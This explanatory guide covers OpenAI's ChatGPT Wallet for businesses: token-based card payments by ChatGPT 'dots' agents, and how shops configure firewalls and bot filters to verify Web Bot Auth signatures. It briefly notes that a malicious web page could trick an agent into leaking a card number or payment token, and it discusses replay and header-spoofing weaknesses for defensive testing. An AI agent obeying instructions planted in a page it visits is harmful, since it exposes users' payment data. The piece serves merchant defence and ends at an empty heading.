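# OpenAI's Commerce Partner Playbook for accepting ChatGPT Wallet payments

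## ChatGPT Wallet and the guidance OpenAI published for businesses

ChatGPT Wallet is an OpenAI payment feature that lets an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on a person's instruction) pay for things on ordinary shop websites once the person has approved the purchase. The agent pays with a payment token, a number that the card network issues in place of the real card number. OpenAI launched Wallet on 13 November 2026 and published the Commerce Partner Playbook alongside it as a guide for businesses that want to accept these purchases. Many shops run defences against automated buyers, such as bots that hoard concert tickets, and those defences can just as easily stop a paying customer's agent.

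### The launch and who can use it

OpenAI built Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, the three card networks whose cards it accepts. Card networks route card payments between banks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the feature starts with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan. Constantin's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (2026) adds that subscribers must be at least 18 and hold an eligible US-issued card.

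Fewer cards are eligible for ChatGPT Wallet than some of the launch coverage suggests. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, mentions only that the card must be a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, a write-up for Korean developers, reports from OpenAI's help page that Wallet accepts only credit cards, not debit cards, and does not accept virtual cards. The help page also lists Chase, which is a bank, alongside the three card networks. Chase customers must also approve the link to Wallet in Chase's mobile app.

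Access had not widened by 16 November, when Park gave the same limits. It may later extend to agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex, two other OpenAI products. The description OpenAI wrote for search engines to show with its announcement mentions them alongside the agents that can use Wallet now, but the announcement gives no date for them. OpenAI says it is starting small to learn from real purchases. Shops are probably getting few Wallet orders for now, because US Pro subscribers with the right kind of card are a small share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

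OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to CNBC reporting cited by Constantin. Users currently confirm every purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that people will eventually let the agent handle purchases entirely on its own, within limits on spending, product category or time period.

### What a dot is

The agents that use Wallet are OpenAI's "dots", which the company presented at its developer conference, DevDay 2026. A dot is a personal agent that works for one user through its own cloud computer and web browser. It can search a site, fill a basket and complete a form much as a person would, but it does this from a data centre rather than from the customer's phone or laptop.

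Park describes the 45-second video that OpenAI released with the launch. A user asks a dot for a gift and gives a budget of about $100. The dot suggests a set of herbs at $59.97 before tax, and the user agrees. The dot then sends an approval request for the full $66.30 and places the order after the user approves.

All of this happens on the shop's existing website, where the dot types the substitute card number into the regular checkout page. The business does not have to build a connection to OpenAI, and the customer still buys directly from the shop. According to OpenAI's account in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), businesses keep control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service.

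### The companies behind a card payment

Knowing who handles an online card payment makes it easier to see where an agent's order can fail. In the video, for example, the user pays for the $66.30 herb set with a Visa card.

The shop sells the goods and runs the checkout page, but it rarely deals with banks itself. It passes the card details to a payment provider, a firm such as Adyen, Checkout.com or Stripe that processes card payments for shops. The payment provider sends a request for approval to the card network, here Visa, which routes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks that the account is open, that $66.30 fits within the credit limit and that the charge does not look fraudulent, then approves or declines it. The answer returns along the same route, usually in a few seconds, and the money is transferred later. American Express often acts as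 both network and issuer, since it issues many of its own cards.

OpenAI supplies the agent and the approval screen, but it does not sell the goods or decide whether the charge goes through.

An order usually has to pass two checks on the shop's side before the card issuer decides whether to approve the payment. The first is a traffic filter, which can't take the card into account because no one has offered one yet. Many websites use a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers in front of the site that answers visitors quickly and often screens out unwanted traffic. A firewall does similar screening. These filters look at things like the visitor's network address, the browser and the pace of the requests, and then let the visitor in, show a puzzle or refuse the connection.

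The risk system is software that scores an order for fraud, using signals such as the delivery address, the device and the customer's past purchases. It then accepts the order, rejects it or sends it to a person for review. A shop may get its risk system from its payment provider or buy one from a specialist. Some scoring can happen after the customer has seen a confirmation page, and an order rejected at that point shows up as a cancellation.

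The two checks fail at different points in a purchase. If the traffic filter stops a dot, the dot never reaches the checkout, and the user has approved nothing. The shop may never notice, because the dot looks like any other blocked bot in its logs. A risk system rejects the order later, after the user has reviewed the items and confirmed with a fingerprint, so the shop turns away a sale that a real customer had explicitly agreed to.

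### Why OpenAI published the playbook

In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave a reason that closely matches these two checks. It wrote that, to take Wallet payments, websites must make sure they do not "inadvertently" block agents, and payment and risk systems must recognise legitimate purchases by agents. Otherwise, the payment is declined or the order is cancelled.

This warning comes from the company that sells the agent, and it describes what may happen rather than counting failed orders. Still, others have described the same problem. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for developers, lists the obstacles that agents meet when they shop through web pages, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software), limits on how fast a visitor may send requests, and other measures against automation. Mastercard has its own reason to stress these obstacles, because the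 guide recommends an alternative in which agents skip the web page and exchange structured data with the shop. But its description fits what a dot does.

OpenAI also says that businesses can accept Wallet "with their existing systems". This is fair for the checkout page, but less so for the filters that block bots. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, argues that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting, because a retailer that tuned its defences to stop automated checkout must now separate the bots it wants from the bots it doesn't. A shop therefore has no new payment method to install, but it may need to change security settings that a different team or an outside supplier often manages.

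The word "inadvertently" also excludes businesses that block agents on purpose, which have no use for the playbook because they don't want the orders. United Airlines said two days before the launch that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and Amazon does not let agents buy on its platform.

### What the playbook covers

The playbook is a web guide in the commerce section of OpenAI's developer site. OpenAI calls the material it released with Wallet "tools and guidance". The press accounts of the playbook date from 13 to 16 November 2026 and describe the text as it was in those first days. OpenAI can revise the page at any time, so businesses should work from the live version and note the date they read it.

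Search engines and AI assistants may still serve older copies of these pages, which can mislead shops. In July 2026 the same address held OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, the documentation for the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an earlier standard through which ChatGPT sends orders directly to a shop's servers. As Park points out, neither the playbook nor the Wallet announcement mentions that protocol. Instructions to build checkout endpoints (addresses on a shop's servers to which ChatGPT sends order data) are for the protocol, not for accepting Wallet payments.

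The press accounts cover different parts of the playbook. Constantin names firewalls, product feeds and business profiles. Pogorelec discusses the traffic filter and the work with payment and risk providers, and Park adds a detail about the data that risk systems should read.

| Subject | What OpenAI asks of a business | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent access | Set the CDN or firewall to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method by which an agent signs its web requests so that a site can verify the sender | Whether a dot can reach the shop and its checkout |
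| Payment and risk recognition | Work with payment and risk providers on spotting agent purchases, and check that the risk system reads the user signals in the Forwarded header, a standard field in a web request | Whether a legitimate order goes through |
| Product feeds | Upload a structured list of products | What ChatGPT can tell people about the products |
| Business profiles | Set up a profile in ChatGPT | How the business appears in ChatGPT |

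Only agent access and payment and risk recognition affect whether a shop can take a payment, and not every shop needs to change anything for them. A small shop with little site filtering and mild risk rules might take a Wallet order even if no one there knows about the playbook. A large retailer with strict bot controls could lose every such order until it changes a setting. It is therefore sensible to check how the existing filters treat a dot before changing anything.

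OpenAI had given similar advice on access before the Wallet launch. Its help page *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* suggested that site operators allowlist traffic from another of its agent browsers, which also signs its requests with Web Bot Auth. That page is about ChatGPT Work, so some details may not apply to dots.

Product feeds and business profiles help people find a business and its products, but they don't affect whether a card payment succeeds. On *Businesses in ChatGPT*, the page where companies sign up, OpenAI invites them to claim their business, keep their details current and, if they are retailers, upload feeds with prices and availability. OpenAI says ChatGPT "may use this information to answer customer questions", which does not guarantee a recommendation. A shop with no profile and no feed can still receive an order, because a dot buys on the shop's own website.

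The two are easily confused because OpenAI launched the profiles in beta on 10 November, three days before Wallet, and then included them in the playbook. *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, which announced the profiles, also introduced Business Agents, which answer customers' questions on behalf of a seller and are open at first to eligible online shops and online service businesses in the US. Setting up a Business Agent does not let dots, which work for buyers, through the firewall.

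Payment and risk recognition depends largely on which suppliers a shop already has. OpenAI says it is working with the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe and the fraud-check firms Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd. These firms may not all recognise a dot's order yet, and a shop's own rules may still block it. A shop that uses one of these firms can ask what the firm has switched on. A shop that uses another provider, or wrote its own fraud rules, will have to raise the matter itself.

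## How a ChatGPT Wallet purchase passes through a shop's checkout

During a Wallet purchase, a shop's systems handle a browser visit, a card number in the payment form and a response from the payment provider. The customer's approval and the creation of the payment token happen outside those systems, between OpenAI, the customer's phone and the card network. OpenAI's demonstration order, the $66.30 set of herbs, illustrates both parts of the process.

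### Adding the card

The user adds a card once, before buying from any shop. Park, drawing on OpenAI's help page and privacy notice, explains that the user can ask the dot for help or open the Wallet menu in the settings. The user then enters the card number, expiry date and security code in a secure form separate from the chat. A payment processor receives these details, while OpenAI gets only a tokenised version of the card and a few details such as its last four digits. The card's issuer may also ask the user to enter a code or confirm in the bank's app.

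The separate form keeps the card number hidden from the dot. A dot reads its chat and the web pages it visits, and a malicious page could try to trick it into repeating any card number it had seen.

### Filling the basket

The dot then chooses a product and works through the shop's checkout until only the payment remains. The shop receives ordinary page requests from the dot's browser, along with the delivery details it needs to ship the herbs and calculate the tax. It doesn't learn the user's budget of about $100, because the user mentioned that only to the dot.

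By the end of this step, tax and any other charges have raised the price from $59.97 to $66.30. The user approves an exact amount, so the shop has to show the final total before it asks for card details. If a checkout adds a handling fee after the customer enters a card, the dot will have asked the user to approve the wrong total.

### What the user approves

The dot now sends the user an approval request showing the shop, the items, the total, the chosen card, the delivery details and the terms of any recurring payment. In the video, the user sees the herb set, its delivery date, the $66.30 total and a Visa card. The user taps Approve and passes a biometric check. If the device doesn't support biometric checks, the user can follow a link or QR code to approve on a phone with the same ChatGPT account. When the device does the check itself, OpenAI doesn't receive the face or fingerprint data.

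According to Park's summary of OpenAI's terms, the approval covers only the shop, items, amount, card and delivery details on that screen. If something important changes before payment, the dot has to ask again. For example, if the herb shop adds a $4.95 delivery charge on its last page, the total rises to $71.25, which is well within the user's budget but more than the $66.30 the user approved. The summary gives no threshold for an important change, so it is unclear whether a difference of a few cents would count.

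While the approval is pending, the shop sees an idle visitor on the payment page. This can cause trouble for shops that hold stock or prices for only a few minutes. OpenAI's announcement gives no time limit for an approval, so a shop that wants these orders should keep idle checkouts open for as long as it can.

Constantin reports that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy, but the launch coverage doesn't mention any way for a shop to get that record. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2025), describes similar data that an agent could pass to a merchant, including the basket's contents, the limits on the transaction and how long the permission lasts. Fourez presents this as an option for merchants that build deeper connections to agents, so a shop with an ordinary card form may not receive it.

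### How a payment token maps to the real card

Once the user approves, the card network issues the payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiry date. The network keeps the link to the real card in its own systems. The dot types the token's details into the shop's card form. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops that want to accept agents with few changes, explains that the form accepts the token because it has the same format as a normal card number. The shop's payment provider passes the token on, and the network replaces it with the real card number before the charge reaches the issuer.

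OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the networks build these tokens. Mastercard's public test documentation covers a similar product, Virtual Card Tokens, which supplies a substitute card for use in web forms. When a cardholder enrols a card, Mastercard creates a token number that stays the same from then on. In the documentation's example, the real card ends in 1234 and expires in September 2026, while its token ends in 0002 and expires in December 2031. At each checkout, the software that fills in the form sends Mastercard the amount and the shop's name and web address. Mastercard returns the token's number and expiry date with a new single-use security code.

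This could explain an apparent mismatch in the descriptions of Wallet. OpenAI receives a tokenised card when the user first adds it, yet the network issues a token after each approval. Both would be true if the token's number were created when the card was added and a new security code after each approval. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, so a shop can't be sure whether a returning customer's dot will use the same number as before.

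A token can also have limits that a plastic card doesn't. Mastercard's guide mentions tokens that work only once, only at one shop, only up to a certain amount or only for a set time. Visa (2026), describing a partnership with OpenAI, says it ties tokens to specific agents and uses. If a thief copied the herb shop's token, a one-shop limit would stop it from working at an electronics store. OpenAI lists the parts of a Wallet token but not its limits, so it isn't clear which of these protections apply to the $66.30 order.

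Mastercard also claims that "even a compromised agent yields no usable payment data", which is too strong for a dot that types a token into a form. Between the approval and the payment, the dot holds a working token that a malicious page could try to steal. Limits on the token reduce what an attacker can do with it but don't make it useless.

Some shops may not be able to take a token. In one test case, a merchant has told Mastercard that it wants only real card numbers, so Mastercard refuses to issue the token and returns an error citing that preference. If Wallet follows the same rule, the user could approve the herbs and never receive them, while the shop would see only an abandoned checkout. A shop that has ever set this preference with Mastercard should ask its payment provider whether it still applies.

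### How a typed token differs from a phone wallet payment

Phone wallets such as Apple Pay also use tokens but send them differently. The customer presses the wallet's button on the checkout page, and the phone sends its token with a cryptogram, a long code it calculates for that one payment using a secret key. The issuer or network can check the cryptogram to confirm that the payment came from that phone. The shop knows the customer is using a phone wallet because the data arrives through the wallet's button rather than the card form.

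A card form has no field for a long cryptogram, so the one-time part has to fit into the security code box, which takes three or four digits. Fourez calls Mastercard's version a Dynamic Token Verification Code and says agents can submit it through a shop's existing checkout form. Very Good Security, a company that handles sensitive payment data for businesses, uses the name "Dynamic Token Verification Value" and describes it as a short cryptogram that replaces the usual three-digit code.

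The short code lets a dot pay at a shop that has done nothing to support Wallet, but on its own it is weaker than a full cryptogram. A guess at the three digits has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, while a full cryptogram is practically impossible to guess. The security of a typed token therefore depends more on its other limits, such as expiring quickly or working at only one shop. The form also gives the shop no sign that an agent is paying, so the herb order looks the same as one from a customer typing in a Visa card.

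### The networks' programmes for agents

All three card networks have programmes that supply tokens to agents: Mastercard Agent Pay, Visa Intelligent Commerce and American Express Agentic Commerce Experiences (ACE). According to Mastercard's guide, the networks vet agents before admitting them, checking, for instance, that an agent gets the consumer's explicit permission and records the request accurately.

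The programmes are older than Wallet. Mastercard reported in autumn 2025 that Citi and US Bank cardholders could already use Agent Pay, and planned to include all its US cardholders by mid-November. Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI on 10 June 2026 and said it would supply tokens, authorisation, agent identification and fraud monitoring. American Express released a developer kit for ACE in April 2026. Pogorelec reports that Luke Gebb, American Express's head of global innovation, called Wallet the company's first ACE integration.

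Shops can expect similar payments from other companies' agents. The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a Visa-owned payment company, describes a single connection to several card networks. Developers' agents can use this connection to fetch a customer's token and complete a purchase.

The programmes also affect what the card issuer knows. Mastercard explains that issuers recognise an agent purchase by its token and can then apply controls meant for such purchases. The bank may therefore know that an agent bought the herbs even when the shop does not.

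### Authorising the charge

Once the token is in the form, the dot submits the order, and the request for $66.30 goes to the issuer like any other card payment. If the issuer approves, the charge goes to the Visa card the user selected, and the user still gets that card's normal rewards. The shop receives the approval but never the real card number. It may still hold or cancel the order based on its own fraud scoring. Otherwise, it shows its confirmation page, and the dot tells the user the purchase is complete.

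Mastercard and Visa also offer shops a way to check that nobody has altered the card details. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes how the agent sends a signed hash, a short code calculated from the card number, expiry date and security code. The shop calculates its own hash from the card details it received in the form. If the two differ, a malicious script may have changed the details or the agent may have mistyped them, and Mastercard advises the shop to decline the payment.

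A shop that requires this hash from a dot might turn away every Wallet order. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the hash, and Mastercard's Level 1 guide lists ChatGPT among the agents that sign their web requests in a general format rather than one of the networks' own. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* warns that the network-specific advice in these guides relies on public information and may change.

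### Checkout code that may need attention

The card form needs no new code, but the systems behind it might need some. Problems are most likely when a shop uses the card number to identify a customer or charges a card more than once for the same order.

#### Card numbers that don't match

At the end of the demonstration, the dot tells the user that it used a virtual card (the payment token) to protect the real one, so the receipt may show a different last four digits. This can confuse customer service, because a customer may write in about a charge to a card ending in 1234 when the shop's records show 0002. Staff should search by order number, email address or amount rather than by card digits. They will also need to know about the mismatch when they send a refund to a token.

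Rules that depend on card numbers may also go wrong. A shop that allows one discount per card may treat the token as a new card and give the same customer the discount twice. The token's first digits, which some checkouts use to identify the card's issuer or type, can also differ from the card's. Mastercard's example includes a payment account reference, which links a token to the underlying account without revealing the card number. Shops that need to recognise returning cards can ask their payment provider whether they receive this reference.

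#### Security codes that work once

Some shops make a small test charge to check a card before taking the full amount, and others automatically retry failed payments. If the token's security code works only once, the test charge could use it up, or the retry could fail even though the original problem has gone. A checkout that never asks for a security code may also be a problem, because the dot has nowhere to enter it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover any of these cases, so a shop with one of these setups should test it with a real Wallet order.

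#### Split shipments and delayed charges

OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover split shipments or delayed charges, and neither does Park's summary of the approval terms. Both could run into the limits that networks can place on tokens. Suppose the herb shop sends two parcels and charges the card separately for each, first $40.00 and then $26.30. The charges add up to the total the user approved, but a single-use token would fail at the second charge. If a shop takes a pre-order and doesn't contact the bank until the order ships six weeks later, the token may have expired.

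It is probably safer for the shop to ask the bank to reserve the full $66.30 when the dot places the order, then collect the money as the goods ship. Many shops already do this. It won't work in every case, because banks release reserved money after a limited time, often about a week, and some payment providers don't let a shop collect one reservation in several parts.

Groceries are harder still because the final weight of a piece of cheese can raise the total after the customer has paid. The rule requiring fresh approval applies to changes before payment, and doesn't establish whether a shop may charge the token a little more afterwards.

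#### Saved cards

A customer may already have a card saved with the shop, but Mastercard says agents can't use it, even after logging in to the customer's account. A payment with a saved card wouldn't include the agent's token, so the issuer couldn't tell that an agent was involved. The agent has to enforce this rule, and the shop needs no new control for it. However, the checkout must offer a clear way to enter another card. If it goes straight from the basket to a saved card, the agent may have nowhere to enter the token.

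Mastercard's rule concerns cards the customer saved earlier, but it doesn't settle whether a shop may save the token from a Wallet order for future purchases. Until OpenAI or the networks clarify this, a shop would do better not to save the token by default, since one limited by time or use may fail later.

#### Subscriptions

Wallet seems to support subscriptions, because the approval screen includes the terms of a recurring payment. A user could presumably approve a monthly herb delivery along with its price and schedule. The shop would need a token that still works in the second month, and it is unclear from Park's summary whether the first approval covers later charges or the user must approve each one.

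Later charges might be possible if the token number stays the same, as in Mastercard's example, but not if the token is single-use. A price rise would be a bigger problem because the user approved the old price. Shops selling subscriptions should watch the first few renewals closely and have a way to ask the customer for another card if a renewal fails.

### From single approvals to preset limits

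OpenAI expects preset limits to replace approval of each purchase, but it has given no date. In a statement that Steele quotes, it promises "enhanced safeguards" for purchases that users approve in advance, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorised.

Preset limits would make checkout somewhat easier. With a limit of $100, the $4.95 delivery charge on the herbs might no longer require a second approval, because $71.25 would still be within the limit. The dot also wouldn't have to leave a basket open while it waited for the user. But the user might not see the shop's name or the final total before the charge went through.

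The networks have already planned for this kind of control. Visa says its system can enforce spending limits, merchant category restrictions and approval requirements. But a merchant category describes the type of shop, not what is in the basket. The network normally receives only the amount and the merchant's details with a card payment, so Visa could stop a purchase from a wine merchant but would have more trouble stopping a bottle of wine in a supermarket order. If OpenAI lets users set limits by product, the dot will probably have to enforce them itself, unless shops start sending the networks itemized purchases.

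## Letting ChatGPT agents through firewalls and bot filters

A dot can't type a token into the herb shop's card form unless the shop's traffic filter lets the form load. Filters that guard against automated buying look for visitors from data centres, browsers under software control and requests that arrive faster than a person could click. A ticket tout's bot has all three traits, and a dot has at least two, because it works through a browser on a cloud computer. The filter would have let the customer in, because they would have visited from a phone or a home network, perhaps with cookies from an earlier order.

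Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest CDNs, treats this as a general problem with agents. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes them as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. Sites could once block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask people to switch them off, but Cloudflare argues that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare gives no date for that, and it sells tools for managing agents. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, similarly argues in its guide *ChatGPT Agent* that "bot-or-not controls" weren't built for software acting on behalf of real people.

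Pogorelec and Park report that the playbook's remedy is to have the CDN or firewall recognise requests signed with Web Bot Auth. A shop with strict filtering needs the signature because older ways of exempting a single bot are unreliable.

### Why user-agent strings and IP lists fall short

Web requests normally carry a user-agent string, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version, but any program can send any string. If the herb shop admitted every visitor whose string contained "ChatGPT", a card thief's bot could get in by adding that word to its own.

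IP addresses are harder to fake, because the site's reply goes to the address the visitor gave. But a list of them is hard to keep accurate. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, points out that cloud providers share addresses between customers and reassign them over time. An old list can therefore block a real ChatGPT agent on a new address and admit other traffic from an address OpenAI no longer uses.

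OpenAI engineer Panero made the same complaint in *OpenAI Use Case*, slides for a 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Panero called IP lists "brittle and clunky" and added that signatures would help, but that setting up keys by hand wouldn't work for large numbers of sites. Web Bot Auth deals with this by letting sites look the keys up automatically.

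Google is more cautious about its own agent. According to Rijo's explainer, it signs only some of the agent's requests, calls its implementation experimental and tells sites to keep address checks as the default. That advice makes sense for an agent whose requests are often unsigned, but it is less useful for dots, whose requests should all be signed.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. OpenAI keeps the private key secret and signs each request with it. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

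The method builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from February 2024 for signing web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how automated visitors should use it. A signed request carries three extra headers, which are labelled fields sent along with the request:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the location of the signer's public keys. For OpenAI's agents, it points to chatgpt.com.
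- **Signature-Input** lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with details such as the key's ID and the time of signing.
- **Signature** holds the signature itself, a string of characters calculated from everything listed in Signature-Input.

The signature must cover at least the domain the agent is visiting, so one made for the herb shop fails at an electronics store. It can also cover the method (whether the request fetches a page or submits data), the page's path and the query parameters, which are the extra values after a question mark in a web address. Covering more parts leaves less for an attacker to change. The signature protects the body of a request, such as a submitted form, only if the agent adds a digest of the body and signs that too.

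Signature-Input must also include a creation time and an expiry time. Rijo reports that the draft recommends an expiry no more than 24 hours away, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A short expiry limits how long someone who copies a signed request can send it again, which is known as a replay. A nonce, a random value meant for one use, can prevent replays if the server records the values it has already received. Cloudflare doesn't keep track of nonces, so it prefers a short expiry.

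When a signed request arrives, the CDN or the shop's own server checks it as follows:

1. It reads Signature-Agent and fetches the signer's list of public keys, or uses a recently saved copy.
2. It finds the key whose ID matches the one in Signature-Input.
3. It confirms that the signature carries the label "web-bot-auth" and hasn't expired.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it actually received, with the parts in the order that Signature-Input lists them.
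5. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that text.
6. It looks up the shop's rule for that signer and allows, limits or blocks the request.

Shops that write their own check should finish by confirming who signed the request, because anyone can buy a domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. The herb shop should admit a signed request only if the signature is valid and the signer is chatgpt.com. An impostor who puts chatgpt.com in the header but signs with another key will fail, because that key isn't in OpenAI's directory.

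The directory also lets OpenAI change keys without asking every shop to update a setting, by publishing a new key beside the old one and removing the old one later. OpenAI has no faster way to cancel a stolen key than deleting it from the directory, and each server would keep accepting the key until its saved copy refreshed.

### A recorded request from August 2025

Castle, which sells bot and fraud detection, recorded a request that shows these parts in use. It told OpenAI's agent to visit a test page and logged the headers that reached its server. The agent belonged to an earlier product, so the values below are a historical example, not settings to copy.

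| Part of the request | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Signer | chatgpt.com |
| Type of key | Ed25519, a common signature algorithm |
| Signed parts | Domain, method, path and the Signature-Agent header |
| Created | 1 August 2025, 13:01:38 UTC |
| Expires | 1 August 2025, 14:01:38 UTC |
| Nonce | Present |
| Label | web-bot-auth |

The signature was valid for exactly an hour, well within the draft's current limit but 60 times as long as Cloudflare suggests. During that hour, someone with a copy of the signed request could have resent it to the same page, unless the server was tracking nonces. Encryption makes it hard to copy a request in transit, but a copy might leak from a server's logs.

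The request submitted data, but the signature didn't cover its body. If a checkout request were signed the same way, the signature would show that OpenAI's agent had sent something to the payment page but wouldn't protect the card number or delivery address in the form. Castle describes these signatures as impossible to forge, which is fair for the parts they cover, as long as the private key stays secret.

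OpenAI's directory listed the public key as valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025, so it was due to expire a week after Castle's test. A shop that had copied the key into its code, as Castle's demonstration script does for simplicity, might then have started rejecting real agents. Castle advises production systems to fetch keys from the directory and refresh them according to their dates.

### What dots send now

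OpenAI's current help page on allowlisting gives the same three headers, the same signer and a key directory on chatgpt.com at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. It doesn't give the key type or how long a signature lasts. A shop's software should read the key type from the directory and the signature's lifetime from the request, rather than assume that the 2025 values still apply.

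The page's title refers to ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, but its Cloudflare instructions now list the traffic as "dots, OpenAI". Shops should check that they have the current version. According to an earlier version, the cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments at launch. The current version encourages sites to allow verified traffic through both sign-in and checkout. A retailer that followed the earlier version may have let the agent browse products but blocked it from payment pages, which would now prevent every Wallet order.

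### Settings at the main suppliers

Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check OpenAI's signatures automatically, so their customers only have to choose how to handle the traffic. Most of them still list it under the names of older OpenAI products, so someone who searches an Akamai or HUMAN console for "dots" could easily conclude that the supplier doesn't support it.

| Supplier | Name to look for | What OpenAI tells sites to do |
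|---|---|---|
| Akamai | ChatGPT Agent | Create a custom bot category, add this bot as a verified bot and set the category to Allow |
| Cloudflare, agent policies | dots, OpenAI | Under Personal Agents in the security settings, choose "Allow (do not block)" |
| Cloudflare, custom firewall rule | ChatGPT Operator, detection ID 129220581 | Allow matching requests or let them skip other checks |
| HUMAN Sightline | ChatGPT Agent | Turn on the rule under Known Bots & Crawlers and select Allow |
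| HUMAN AgenticTrust | ChatGPT Agent | Review what the agent has permission to do |
| Vercel | ChatGPT Agent (chatgpt-operator) | Nothing |

The custom category at Akamai is worth the extra steps because it lets a shop admit OpenAI's agent and keep other AI agents and fetchers out. Akamai normally groups ChatGPT Agent with these others, so blocking the whole group also blocks dots.

A shop on another CDN can check signatures itself. SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace, did this with Kong, software that manages traffic to a company's servers. This takes more work, so a small shop would probably do better to ask its CDN when support is coming.

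Large shops often have several filters in a row, perhaps a CDN, then a bot-management service, then a firewall at the hosting company, and each one can block a ChatGPT agent. OpenAI advises sites to make sure intermediate systems preserve all three signature headers. A genuine request also fails if the CDN changes the shop's public domain to an internal server name before a second filter checks the signature, because the signed text no longer matches. It is simplest to check the signature at the outermost layer and pass the result inward.

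### Defaults that block agents

Some shops may be blocking agents without having chosen to. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026), a guide for nonprofits published on 27 October, reports that new Cloudflare defaults block shopping agents on some sites but let them through on sites without ads. A shop without ads may therefore have nothing to change, but one that earns money from advertising should check its settings.

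A week later, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced more controls for personal agents, the category that includes dots. Rijo reports that site owners can now see which agents visit and block some of them only on pages with ads. A magazine could use this to keep agents away from its articles while still selling to them in its gift shop, though the setting could also block sales if the shop's pages carry ads.

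### Admitting agents to some pages only

An allow rule can cover only part of a site. The herb shop could admit verified dots to its product pages, basket and checkout, but not to the page for checking gift card balances, which thieves use to test stolen codes. On Cloudflare, it could do this with a custom rule that combines the detection ID with page paths. The rule has to cover everything a purchase needs, such as the address lookup and the delivery calculator, or the dot won't be able to complete the purchase.

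Cloudflare's "skip" option lets matching requests bypass whichever protections the shop selects. The herb shop should skip the bot filter that would stop the dot, but keep its rate limits and its defences against malicious input.

Rate limits also need thought, because many dots may share an address. If the shop allows 60 requests a minute from each address, and ten dots there each make ten requests a minute, they exceed the limit and the shop turns away ten paying customers who were behaving normally. Counting requests by browsing session avoids this, but a dishonest client can keep opening new sessions. The shop could therefore add a much higher limit for all traffic signed by OpenAI.

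Salesforce gives similar advice for its commerce software. *Salesforce Puts the Commerce API Behind the Edge* (2026) describes a guide that suggests rate-limiting AI crawlers and AI search bots, rather than blocking them, on functions that use a lot of computing power, such as product search. These bots gather information and don't buy anything, but the same approach could protect a shop's search from a dot comparing hundreds of products.

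### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA can stop a ChatGPT agent even after the agent's signature has been verified. An allow rule for verified agents can normally remove a CAPTCHA shown by the CDN, but it has no effect on one that the shop's own code puts on the login or payment page, because that CAPTCHA is part of the page.

OpenAI's help page gives no advice about CAPTCHAs. The CDN could add a header to each request recording whether it verified the agent, so that the checkout can skip the CAPTCHA for verified agents. The CDN must delete any such header that arrives from outside, or a bot could add it and skip the CAPTCHA too. The shop could also reserve the CAPTCHA for suspicious behaviour, such as trying several cards in a few minutes.

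Some CAPTCHAs show no puzzle and score each visitor's behaviour in the background. A person testing the checkout never notices them, but an agent may get a low score and an error message with no explanation. When agent orders fail, it is worth asking the developers whether the checkout uses one.

### Testing the configuration

The most useful test is a real purchase by a dot, from the product page to the confirmation. This currently requires a US Pro subscriber with an eligible card. A shop without such a subscriber can check its CDN logs instead. If they include requests from "dots, OpenAI" on product pages but never on the payment page, something in between is probably stopping the dots.

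Salesforce's guide recommends starting every new rule in logging mode, which records what the rule would have blocked, before switching it to blocking. The herb shop could log a new checkout rule's matches for a week and check them for verified dots.

A developer can also test whether the exception is too wide by sending a request with chatgpt.com in the Signature-Agent header and a made-up signature. If that request is treated like one with a valid signature, the filter is accepting the header without checking the signature. An old request replayed from the logs should also fail, because its signature has expired.

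Shops that write their own verification code have to handle finer details. SeatGeek's engineers found that, to verify requests from ChatGPT's agent, their code had to leave query parameters out of the path, put the name of each signed part in double quotes, and avoid adding a second pair of quotes to the Signature-Agent value. It also had to read the order of the signed parts from each request instead of assuming a fixed one. A mistake in any of these makes a genuine signature fail verification. The engineers found the problems by running real requests through Cloudflare's open-source library and comparing the text it produced with the text from their own code.

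### Who signs requests so far

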